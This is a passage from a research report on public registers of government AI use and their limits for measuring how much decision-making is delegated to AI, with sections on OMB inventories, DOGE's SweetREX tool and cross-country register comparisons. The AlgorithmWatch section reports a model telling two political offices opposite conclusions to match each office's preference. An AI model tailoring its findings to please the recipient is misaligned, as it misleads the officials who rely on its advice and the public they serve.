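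An outside researcher could try the same correction, because OMB's form, like some Dutch entries, includes a start date. Reconstructing earlier years would also require the old files, since retired uses drop out of later inventories.

The audit also provides a rare direct measure of how much of an agency's AI inventory the public can see. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory and published 49 of them, or 46 per cent. By June 2025 the inventory had 126 uses, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research that the agency did not have to disclose.

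Even the internal inventory was incomplete. It left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online, partly because staff did not realise that the rules applied to AI from contractors. It also left out the AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. Procurement staff had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts, so the inventory may have missed other AI tools from contractors.

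GAO found at least one problem in each of 62 entries. Staff cuts in 2025 made this worse, because the team responsible for the inventory stopped its quality reviews and accepted partial entries. The problem most relevant to delegation involved a model that helps choose tax returns for audit. The IRS first developed it for research, and two other units now use it to pick taxpayers they suspect of underpaying. All three uses share one entry. GAO thought they should be separate, while the IRS argued that their goals were similar. Under the IRS's approach, a model can spread from research to enforcement without adding to the count.

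### How the definition of high-impact AI changed

OMB's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had two categories of risky AI. "Rights-impacting" AI affected matters such as civil liberties, housing or access to public services, and "safety-impacting" AI affected human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) merged them into a single category, high-impact AI. Under both memoranda, AI falls into these categories if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects.

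The main difference is in the accompanying lists of purposes that agencies must presume to be risky, such as predicting reoffending or deciding on benefits. In 2024 the presumption about rights applied if an agency used AI "to control or significantly influence the outcomes", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance*. In 2025 it applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The 2024 wording clearly covered a score that strongly influences an official alongside other evidence, but an agency could argue that the 2025 wording does not.

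The new wording seems to have had a modest effect on existing entries. Of the uses that Brookings could match, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the justice department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. This supports Friedler and Selbst's view that the set of covered systems stayed largely the same, but only for uses that agencies had already classified under the old rules.

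New uses are harder to judge. Agencies placed 110 of them in a new category for AI that was presumed to be high-impact but then judged not to be. Offices in the same department also read the definition of high-impact differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the label when AI was not "the" principal basis for action, while Customs and Border Protection kept it even when AI was not the sole basis. OMB's wording, "a principal basis", allows for more than one, so Customs and Border Protection's reading looks closer to the text. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's reading could exclude a large share of AI-assisted decisions. Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

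Agencies also have a reason to avoid labeling uses "high-impact". They had until early April 2026 to put safeguards in place for those uses or stop them, and FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, in some cases removing the label. OMB's combined file therefore shows the inventories only at one point in time. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, for example, shows a version from May, after OMB published its file.

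The 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses the year before. Their share of all uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent, partly because NASA added hundreds of entries and labelled only one high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, and these make up more than half of its own inventory. The health department labelled only two of its 447 uses high-impact, although its inventory includes a tool that flags grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

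### Questions about appeals and human control

The American form covers 21 of the 23 subjects that Das and Guha compared across countries, more than any other register. It also has the lowest average completion, at 54.9 per cent. Some blanks are by design, because OMB requires answers to nine questions about risk only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Even if agencies answered the question about appeals for every high-impact use, that answer could still be blank in 88 per cent of the inventory's entries.

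AI Analytics counted the answers for the 445 high-impact uses alone.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Training for staff who use the AI | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

People may have a way to appeal even where an agency left the answer blank. Some of these uses were also still in development or on trial, so agencies did not have to answer for them. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and still found that more than 85 per cent lacked some of the required information. It counted answers of "in progress" as missing, which is reasonable for a system that already affects people.

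Even complete answers would provide only part of the information needed to measure delegation. The form has no question about who makes the final decision, how many decisions the AI affects or how often staff reject its output. The question about a fail-safe is the closest to one about human control, but a fail-safe can be automatic. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, without a person's approval.

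The 2024 memorandum would have made delegation easier to measure. It required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, and agencies could have counted those notices. It also required agencies to let people choose a human alternative where practicable. The 2025 list of minimum safeguards omits both requirements but still requires human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

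### One entry: a risk score for prisoners

The justice department's inventory includes PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which predicts how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Brookings notes that the tool has in the past been linked to decisions about who is eligible for early release.

The inventory shows which department uses the tool, what it predicts and that it relies on personal information. It also seems to list the tool twice. One office classified it as high-impact and another as not high-impact, although OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for determinations about recidivism. A count of all uses would therefore include the tool twice, but a count of high-impact uses would include it once.

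Neither entry gives details of safeguards, so readers cannot tell from the inventory whether a prisoner can challenge a score. They also cannot tell how much the outcome depends on the score. Suppose a prison scores 1,000 people and the rules bar the 400 with the highest scores from early release. The score would determine the outcome for those 400, even if an official signed each refusal. If officials could instead weigh the score against a prisoner's conduct and release some of the 400, the decisions would be AI-assisted, and the number released would show how much the officials' judgement mattered.

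## Policymaking, lawmaking and office use of AI that registers leave out

Most of the systems in these registers, like the prisoner risk score, affect operational decisions. The rules for inclusion favour such systems. Canada's Directive applies to administrative decisions, and Britain's scope policy excludes most policy models and ad hoc use of assistants such as Copilot. But states exercise much of their power through policy decisions, such as setting a rule on late claims for housing benefit, which affects everyone who misses the deadline.

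The American inventories include some tools for policymaking, although the form suits them poorly. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists models that estimate the probability of an economic event in the next twelve months. The Fed's monetary affairs division runs them, so the estimates may inform decisions on interest rates, which affect the whole economy. The Fed classified the models as not high-impact, so it did not have to answer the questions about risk. This is defensible if the estimate is one of many that policymakers see, but the entry doesn't show how much weight they give it.

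### The AI Deregulation Decision Tool

In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) promoted software for finding federal regulations to repeal. DOGE aimed to cut about half of a list of 200,000 rules, according to Marcus in *DOGE plans to use AI to identify 50% of 200,000 federal regulations*. The AI Deregulation Decision Tool, also called SweetREX, used a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Agencies had already tried algorithms for reviewing old rules, and a 2023 report by the Administrative Conference of the United States includes case studies from the health and transportation departments. DOGE's tool would also draft the legal documents for a repeal.

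DOGE's slides and instructions for staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), released in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), give the clearest account of how the tool worked. It analysed each section of the regulations and recorded in a spreadsheet row whether a statute required that section. Policy staff agreed or disagreed, and lawyers could review their answers. The software then turned the spreadsheet into a marked-up regulation and draft legal notices. DOGE planned two more programs for that August and September, one to sort public comments into groups of similar arguments and another to draft the final rule around the arguments that staff selected.

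Staff could overrule the tool in either direction, but they had to write more to keep a section than to delete it.

| Tool's finding | Staff response | Result | Explanation expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required by statute | Agree | Delete | None |
| Not required by statute | Disagree | Keep, then look for parts to delete | Three to four sentences |
| Required by statute | Agree | Keep, then look for parts to delete | None |
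| Required by statute | Disagree | Delete | About one sentence |

DOGE also told staff to treat elimination as "the default case". TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* repeats a Washington Post report that HUD had used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. If the tool had marked half of those for deletion, staff could have accepted the deletions without writing anything, but would have had to write roughly 1,600 to 2,200 sentences to keep all the marked sections.

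DOGE assured agencies in its slides that their own teams would make all the decisions, so the decisions would count as AI-assisted. But it is doubtful that staff could check much of the tool's work. DOGE estimated that analysing and reviewing more than 100,000 public comments with the tool would take 2.4 hours, or less than a tenth of a second per comment. The tool's findings about statutes are also hard to verify. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court ruling much more easily than whether it fits every relevant precedent. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts the tool's finding that no statute requires a section must search for a statute it may have missed.

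The tool had to do more than look up statutes. Its nine criteria included whether a regulation's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh the public benefits, and whether it put undue burdens on small businesses. Such judgements involve a great deal of discretion, and the people who chose the criteria and wrote more than 8,000 words of instructions for the model exercised some of it. The government withheld parts of the slides about those instructions under a freedom of information exemption for internal deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the instructions influenced the results.

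The spreadsheet would be an unusually good source for measuring delegation because staff had to choose "agree" or "disagree" for each section, so HUD could calculate an override rate from one column. A low rate would need careful interpretation, since people tend to accept a default, particularly when rejecting it means extra writing.

It is unclear whether the tool changed any regulations. The Washington Post, as quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, reported that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the released files could not tell from them whether HUD had written or repealed any rule on the tool's advice. The government's official journal of rules did not settle the matter either.

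HUD's AI inventory does not list the tool, as FedScoop also found. HUD may have broken the rules, which cover tools from outside suppliers and tools still on trial. But OMB counts a use as retired only if it appeared in the previous year's inventory, so if HUD adopted the tool in summer 2025 and dropped it before the December deadline, it apparently never had to report it. An annual inventory can therefore miss a short project even if its effects on the law last for decades. HUD may also have thought the tool belonged to somebody else. According to Democracy Forward, the legal organisation that obtained the HUD files, OMB introduced a SweetREX program for planning changes to regulations.

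### Drafting federal rules with a chatbot

The Department of Transportation has gone furthest in planning to write new rules with AI. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft a proposed rule, ProPublica reported the following month. The presenter entered a few keywords and got a document that looked like a formal proposal, although one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. Employees remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues that rules needed only to be "good enough".

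A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. This is the most specific report of a federal rule drafted with AI, but it relies on one anonymous source. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing.

Officials still choose the rule if Gemini writes only the preamble, which explains it. But the preamble matters because agencies must give reasons for their rules and courts examine those reasons. An official who starts from a fluent justification drafted by Gemini may never discover that the case for the rule is weak.

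Inventories do include some of this work. Ascher notes that the Treasury reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each public comment as supporting or opposing a proposed rule, and a similar one at the Department of Transportation. The Federal Reserve lists a system for processing comments and says that a person verifies its recommendations. If such a tool misses an important argument, officials may never consider or respond to it, and a court could strike down the rule as a result.

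Agencies report common uses of AI as a group, and one of these is "first drafts of documents". Drafting a rule with Gemini could be reported under that entry, which doesn't distinguish a railway safety standard from a press release. The Department of Transportation lists its common uses separately in the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), which covers October to mid-November 2025, before the demonstration.

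### Legislatures and courts

The registers described so far cover administrative bodies, so they reveal little about how legislators use AI. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, trace the first law written entirely by AI to Brazil in 2023. The law, passed in the city of Porto Alegre, concerned the cost of replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written the text. People still made the decision, since he chose the aim and his colleagues approved the wording, but his colleagues had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes a chatbot makes.

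Within a year of the Brazilian law, the French government had its own model, LLaMandement, to summarise parliamentary amendments for the officials who prepare its response. This use may matter more than drafting one law, because amendments can arrive in their thousands and a busy official may read little beyond the summary. If a summary leaves out an exception that protects a small group, the government could oppose the amendment without knowing about that protection.

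Legislative staff also use AI without any official project. Schneier and Sanders report that, by the end of 2024, 20 per cent of staff in US state legislatures said they used it and another 40 per cent were considering it.

Most of the newer cases involve revising existing law or drafting bills inside government. *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, September 2025) mentions proposals in Ohio, Virginia and the US Congress to use AI to revise large bodies of rules. *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (GW Regulatory Studies Center) describes Virginia's planned tool, which looks for discrepancies between regulations and the statutes that authorise them, and for requirements the state did not have to impose. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said that he tried an AI tool on his government's pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, "even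 down to specific wording", but he gave no details of the tool.

Judges can consult a chatbot just as privately. Schneier and Sanders cite a Colombian judge who publicly used AI to help make a ruling in 2023 and a US appeals judge who asks AI for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words. They note that a judge may have no duty to disclose such use.

### How chatbots could influence officials

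*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is mainly about officials who ask a chatbot to summarise a subject, suggest options or draft advice. This use of AI is much less visible than Albania's "AI minister", a system called Diella for handling public procurement. The group examined official guidance, public registers and academic work in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, made freedom of information requests, and ran its own small tests.

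It warns that a chatbot's answer determines which facts an official sees, which arguments look respectable and which options seem to exist. It does not argue that officials have handed their decisions to chatbots. Checking for factual errors does little to prevent this influence, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the strongest objection. The effect could also spread through an organisation. If ten officials ask similar questions and get similar answers, their minister may mistake these for ten independent opinions.

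AlgorithmWatch tested how far the wording of a request could change the advice. In one prompt, it asked a model to reply to two German politicians' offices about strict AI regulation. The centre-left office was worried about powerful companies and the centre-right office about the cost of compliance, and both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to the centre-right office that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence both times.

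The prompt somewhat encouraged this result, since it told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient and each email stated a preference. But officials might well write such prompts, because some government guidance advises them to mention who a briefing is for.

In another test, a model scored an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when AlgorithmWatch attributed it to a university economics institute. The same argument scored 0.58 when AlgorithmWatch attributed it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power, because the model rated it as implausible that the foundation would make it. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent.

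AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that such changes did not always occur, and it did not try to measure how often they did. The tests make the influence plausible but cannot show how often it changes a decision in a real ministry.

### Why official documents show so little of this

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He asks for a structure and a few more ideas, reflects, and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts he had written as minister, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in that role. The ministry may regard this use as private, but a minister could probably not keep five to ten hours of it a week separate from his job.

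The British government released seven ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, after New Scientist requested them. In one, Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests for prompts as "vexatious". In October 2025 the German government answered a parliamentary question about its AI mostly by referring to material it had already published.

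Better disclosure of individual tools would solve only part of the problem, because one assistant serves thousands of tasks. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its staff, had one entry in the British register, although it had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. Some of those messages may have asked for a shorter email and others for the arguments against a tax, but the message count does not show how many were of each kind.

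The government was winding Redbox down by that October, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free for many departments. The register excludes ad hoc use of general assistants, so it could list one fewer tool in active use just as more officials gained access to a similar one.

The American list of common uses shows roughly how many people use AI for a task, but not how much influence it has. The Federal Reserve reports that 1,001 to 5,000 people use or have licences for chatbots to draft documents and briefings, and gives the same range for summarising long reports. Either number could grow almost fivefold without changing the published answer. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a smaller agency that decides disputes over workplace safety penalties, answered "no" for both tasks in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), although up to 100 people there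 use AI to improve their writing. These categories overlap, since an employee who asks the software to rewrite a weak paragraph could reasonably count that as either drafting or improving.

Suppose a housing minister asks for options on late benefit claims. An official consults a chatbot, which suggests a stricter deadline, a fine or a longer form, and the official passes these on. The minister freely picks the longer form. A register entry could truthfully state that a person made the decision, yet the chatbot had already narrowed the choice by leaving out the option of accepting late claims. The research organisation RAND calls this agenda control.

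### The case for leaving these uses out

Listing every use would take far too much staff time. A British record takes three to five hours to write, so a department with 5,000 chatbot users would need 150,000 to 250,000 hours to record ten tasks for each of them. OMB calls individual reporting of common commercial AI "impracticable", which is true for routine tasks.

Governments also have good reasons to keep individual prompts confidential. Officials need to explore bad ideas before rejecting them, and a minister should be able to ask a basic question without the press reporting it. If governments published every prompt, some officials would probably switch to chatbots on their own phones, which would be even harder to monitor. Prompts may contain information about members of the public. But these arguments hardly apply to total usage figures. A ministry could publish how many staff used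 an AI assistant to prepare advice without revealing any of the advice.

The American, British and Canadian rules exempt military or intelligence bodies, so the registers omit an entire area of state power. For example, when GAO studied how 12 agencies used generative AI, it had to leave the defence department out of its review of the inventories. Governments have a strong case for secrecy, since an entry could help an adversary evade a surveillance system or attack a weapon. But the omission is a serious problem for measurement, because Kulveit and colleagues consider AI's role in the security apparatus an important sign of disempowerment. Any total from these registers describes civilian government and could stay flat while armies and intelligence agencies delegated much more to AI.

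### What other data could show

Usage logs are the most detailed alternative to registers. An agency could sample its staff's conversations with an AI assistant, classify them by task, and publish the proportion that involved policy options, legal drafting or individual cases. Some of the material may already exist, because the Department of Transportation (2026) committed to official retention schedules for AI-generated records. Logs don't record what an official did with an answer, and they miss use through personal accounts.

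Staff surveys can cover those accounts if people trust that their answers are anonymous. The survey of state legislatures asked about use in general. A more useful survey would ask how often staff took an option or a conclusion from a chatbot, and whether they looked for alternatives before passing it on. People may not notice or remember such influence, so it would help to compare their answers with a sample of logs.

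Procurement data are easier to obtain, but they measure access to AI rather than use. The British justice ministry agreed a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT, and the US Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to estimated numbers of licences for each type of common use. Such figures overstate use because some licences will go unused. They can also understate it when software is free, since a department that replaced a paid assistant with the free Copilot Chat would appear to be cutting back.

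For regulations, asking about each rule would be better than asking about each tool. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, describes a comment that his organisation, Governing for Impact, submitted on a proposed federal rule. The comment asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, what prompts it entered, what the software produced, how staff used the results and how they checked them. With those answers, a reader could compare the first draft with the published rule and see what officials had changed. Ascher is unsure that US law requires agencies to disclose every such use, but thinks they probably must at least give a reasoned reply to comments that make a legal case for disclosure.

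## What the registers share and where they differ

The British, Dutch, Canadian and American registers follow different rules about what to include, so a researcher cannot rank the four countries by their totals alone. Das and Guha tried to make such lists comparable. In June and July 2026 they searched for public lists of government AI and found 17 national ones. They left out three, from Australia, China and India, because they could not get the underlying data. They kept the other 14 and added two multi-country collections: Public Sector Tech Watch, a mainly European dataset, and a combined list from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development.

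These 16 sources contained 8,368 records on 72 countries. Das and Guha excluded registers run by a single city or agency, so Amsterdam's own register is missing, but the city's entries in the national register are included. Some systems appear in more than one source, so there are fewer distinct systems than records.

### Common fields and missing ones

The sources use different headings for similar information, so Das and Guha sorted the headings into 23 subjects and noted which subjects each form covers. This made the forms comparable but lost some detail. For example, "human review required" and "human involved in the final decision" both count as human involvement, although a person can review a system's output without deciding anything.

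All 16 forms have fields for the system's name and the body responsible for it. Fifteen cover the type of technology, and 14 have a description and a stage of development. Fields that would help someone challenge a system are much rarer. Das and Guha found a field for appeals only in the American form, for risks only in the Dutch and American forms, for legal basis only in the French and Dutch forms, and for external evaluation only in the French and American forms.

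Das and Guha's counts of forms that cover appeals and risks are too low because they leave out Britain. The UK government guidance has a field for each, and the current version of the form still covers appeals. This brings the counts to at least two forms for appeals and at least three for risks. Das and Guha may have worked from the searchable list of British records, which contains much less information than the full records. Even with this correction, most of the forms have neither field.

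Das and Guha measured how similar two forms are by dividing the number of subjects that both cover by the number that at least one covers. Two forms with ten subjects each, seven of them in common, would score 7/13, or 0.54. The average across all 120 pairs was 0.53, with a range of 0.21 to 0.85. Chile and Colombia had the most similar forms, but the next closest pair was Mexico's register and the European dataset, so neighbouring countries do not consistently use similar forms.

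If governments were copying each other or settling on a common standard, forms introduced at about the same time might be more alike. Pairs introduced within two years of each other were slightly more similar, scoring 0.540 compared with 0.504 for the rest. Das and Guha shuffled the dates among the registers and found that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. With only 16 forms, the test could easily miss a modest trend, but there is no sign yet of a common form that would make international comparison easy.

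Longer forms also tend to have more gaps. Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore completed every field for every record, but Argentina's form covers only five subjects and Singapore's eight, compared with 21 in the American form. A completed field may also be uninformative. In the British record for the Universal Credit advances model, the field for scale contains only a statement that the figure is withheld.

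### Why a larger register may list fewer working systems

The sources also differ in the stages of development they include. Among records with a stated stage, 91 per cent in the Dutch register were operational, while 65.5 per cent in Colombia's register and 44.6 per cent in the American inventory were still in development.

Much of this difference probably comes from the reporting rules. MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), the Dutch interior ministry's guide to its form, makes it optional to list algorithms that are in development or no longer in use. American agencies must report both but can drop a retired use after a year.

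These rules can reverse a ranking. The American inventory has 3,611 entries and the Dutch register had 1,507 when Das and Guha collected their data, so the American total is 2.4 times as large. But if 91 per cent of the Dutch entries were operational, the Netherlands listed about 1,370 working systems, compared with 1,040 deployed uses in the American file. Even this comparison favours the Netherlands, because its register includes many algorithms that follow hand-written rules, which the American inventory excludes.

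### How often two lists contain the same system

Das and Guha could compare the national registers of seven countries with one or both of the international collections. They used software to find 490 possible pairs of records with similar titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions. They checked each pair by hand and accepted 81 as the same system or use. Eighty of these came from four comparisons with the European dataset.

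| Country | Records in national register | Records in European dataset | Found in both | Share of European records also in national register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% |

The last column is not a reliable estimate of each register's coverage. It would be one if the European dataset were a random sample of each country's systems and the matching had found every system in both lists. The Dutch register's 1,507 entries would then be about 5 per cent of all Dutch systems, which implies a total of around 28,000. The same calculation gives Norway about 240. The Netherlands is a larger country, but it is very unlikely to have more than a hundred times as many systems.

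The two lists of Dutch systems have different purposes. Das and Guha took records from the European dataset only if AI was the main technology, and about 41 per cent of all the records they took were pilots. The Dutch register mostly contains working systems, many of which aren't AI. The matching also paired each record with only one other. If the European dataset listed a software package once and 60 Dutch municipalities had each registered it, at most one of the 60 entries could count as a match.

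Das and Guha acknowledge that they had no complete list of true matches, so they could not estimate how many they missed. Differences in language, naming and update timing could have hidden some matches, so the true overlap is probably higher than the table shows. Norway's high figure needs caution too. If the European dataset drew on Norway's list, for example, the two would agree closely even if both had missed most of the country's systems.

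The low overlap is therefore poor evidence of how many systems a country has, but it suggests that no single list is complete, because many systems in the European dataset have no identifiable counterpart in a national register. Das and Guha recommend using the sources together and recording where each record came from, instead of adding the totals.

### Four layers of visibility

Das and Guha explain these differences with a four-layer framework. The first layer is institutional scope, which determines the bodies and systems that enter a register. The second is the design of the form, which limits what bodies can record about a system. The third is reporting, or how much of the form the bodies complete. The fourth is the public picture of the government's AI that results from the first three, so Das and Guha conclude that registers are not censuses.

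The framework helps identify why information is missing. A researcher might want to know whether tenants can appeal against a housing agency's risk score. If the agency is exempt from the register, the problem is scope, and only a change in the rules would help. If the form has no field for appeals, the government needs to add one. If the field exists but is blank, the government needs to enforce its existing rules.

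For future registers, Das and Guha suggest a common core that includes an identification number, the responsible body, the stage of development and the date of the last update. Governments could add modules on subjects such as human involvement, risk and how people can contest a decision. This would make it much easier to compare lists of systems. But neither the core nor the suggested modules include the number of decisions, so the registers could be consistent and complete without showing how much each system is used.

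### What the four national forms cover

Measuring delegation requires at least six pieces of information about each system. The table shows which of these each of the four national forms collects.

| Information | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Frequency and scale of use | No | No | No |
| Total decisions in the programme | No | No | No | No |
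| Human role | Yes | Yes | No | Only staff training and a fail-safe, for high-impact uses |
| Override rate | No | No | No | No |
| Appeals | Yes, but compulsory only for fully automated decisions with significant effects | No | No | Yes, for high-impact uses |
| Date of change | Publication date only | Start month, end month and last edit | One date for each system | Start date |

Only Britain's form has a field for scale, and departments can fill it with counts of messages or referrals instead of decisions. No form has a field for the total number of decisions in the programme. Without that total, a reader cannot tell whether a system that handled 40,000 benefit claims last year handled nearly all of the agency's claims or 1 per cent of them. The total may be available in ordinary statistics on the benefit, but an analyst would have to find it and check that it covered the same claims and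 year.

The Dutch field for human intervention is the most open-ended. MinBZK instructs public bodies to describe how people use, check and adjust a system's results, and to say so if nobody does. Its model answer describes a traffic light system that someone monitors day and night, with staff able to change the lights by hand if the algorithm makes a mistake. This is supervision of the whole system, which is quite different from an official reviewing each decision, but both would be reasonable answers in the same field.

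The Dutch form has no separate field for appeals, but bodies can mention them elsewhere. In its instructions for the field on advantages and disadvantages, MinBZK suggests that the efficiency of cars that scan for parking offences justifies a higher chance of a wrong fine, and adds that people can always object. A researcher who searched only the field for human intervention would miss any appeals mentioned there.

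MinBZK's guide also explains some of the duplication in the Dutch register. Each entry can name only one organisation, so public bodies that use the same algorithm have to register it separately.

The Dutch form has the best information on dates. Each entry can give the months in which the organisation started and stopped using the algorithm, and the public Algorithm Register shows when the entry was last edited. For example, the entry for a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers was last edited on 16 April 2026. The date alone doesn't show whether the inspectorate changed the decision tree or only the wording of its entry.

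In the United States, FedManager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* reported that the 2025 form replaced several questions about deployment dates with one question. This saves agencies time but makes it harder to trace how a use developed. OMB forbids agencies to reassign a retired use's identification number after dropping that use from their inventories, which at least prevents researchers from linking two unrelated systems.

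Canada's first register has 23 columns, according to Scassa, but these include French and English versions of the same information. In June 2026, the Government of Canada reported substantial progress towards a second version, due by the end of the year. If that version added fields for the number of decisions and the human role, Canada would match Britain on those two items.

Changes to a register's form can also make its data harder to compare over time. When MinBZK introduced version 1.0 of the Dutch form, it removed the separate field for whether an algorithm is self-learning. Organisations now give that information in a longer technical description. A researcher tracking the share of self-learning algorithms would have to switch from counting answers to reading text, which could change the measured share even if the algorithms stayed the same.

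### Disclosure in other countries

Most governments publish less than these four. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 countries use AI in government. Australia, Canada and Estonia have compulsory repositories, which are central lists of AI uses that may be open only to the government. The OECD found that just six countries had an open register: Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

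Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey, so the compulsory American inventory is missing from these figures. The answers cover only 2023 and 2024, before Canada published its AI Register, and the OECD may have counted Canada's published impact assessments instead.

The OECD also found that only 10 of the 36 countries measured any effects of their uses of AI. A government that does not measure what its systems achieve may not have counted the decisions they affect either. If so, agencies would have to start counting those decisions before they could fill in a register field for the number.

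Disclosure is also rare outside the OECD. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared 135 countries using evidence from local researchers covering November 2023 to September 2025. It found that 58 per cent had some policy on making AI transparent or explainable, the highest share for any type of policy in the index. Only 18 per cent required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest share.

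The 18 per cent, or about 24 countries, is not a count of countries with compulsory registers. Adams and colleagues cite the Netherlands as a good example because its open government law gives people a right to information, but public bodies there join the Algorithm Register voluntarily. They also found credible evidence in 35 countries that governments had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as identifying people in public by their faces. Policing and security systems are often exempt from registers, so even a good register could omit a country's most worrying uses of AI.

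### German platforms and what readers can check

Germany has no federal algorithm register, but several platforms list AI systems there. Peljto and colleagues examined two of them in 2026. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities", or MaKI) lists systems in public administration, while the Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS) mainly covers research and industry. MaKI opened in January 2025 with 46 working applications. By May 2026 it had 115, plus 205 that were being planned, developed or retired.

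The researchers turned the goals of a published proposal for a German national register into checklists. They then checked the two platforms for each item, marking it as present, absent, partly present or impossible to check from outside. Both platforms covered basic facts, such as a system's purpose and owner, reasonably well, but covered risks poorly. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation.

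Outsiders could not see how MaKI's staff verify entries or how soon a new system has to appear in the register. Researchers need to know how long registration usually takes before they can treat a rise in entries as a rise in use.

The study tested what an informed outsider could find and did not measure how well ordinary readers understood it. Peljto and colleagues point out that its charts weight every item equally, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment. The results are therefore more useful for identifying gaps than as a score.

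The team behind the Dutch national register, Algoritmeregister, interviewed users and watched them use the site. Most found it clear, easy to use and reliable, and their most common request was for fewer empty or badly completed fields. This is more favourable than Nieuwenhuizen's finding that outside users did not find the registers useful. Both can be true, since a site can be easy to read but lack the information a watchdog needs. People may also be more polite when the register's own team is asking.

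### Australia's agency statements

Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a statement describing how they use AI in general, instead of an entry for each system. A statement can cover office chatbots that would never get their own register entry, but it might not name any particular system. Two agencies could publish very similar statements even if one used an AI tool for ten decisions and the other used it for ten million.

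A team led by the University of Sydney reviewed the statements in February 2026. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), very few had the clear, direct link that the government recommends, and their quality varied widely. The team found no statement for 30 bodies that it thought the policy might cover, but the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considered those bodies outside it. The researchers recommended an explicit list of the bodies covered, which would also let analysts calculate the compliance rate.

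They also wanted all the statements in one place, and a stricter standard so that agencies could not comply without giving meaningful information. A central register now exists, but it has no version history, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*. The tracker therefore saves a copy of each statement every day. By 12 June 2026, it had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements in seven months, or about four per statement.

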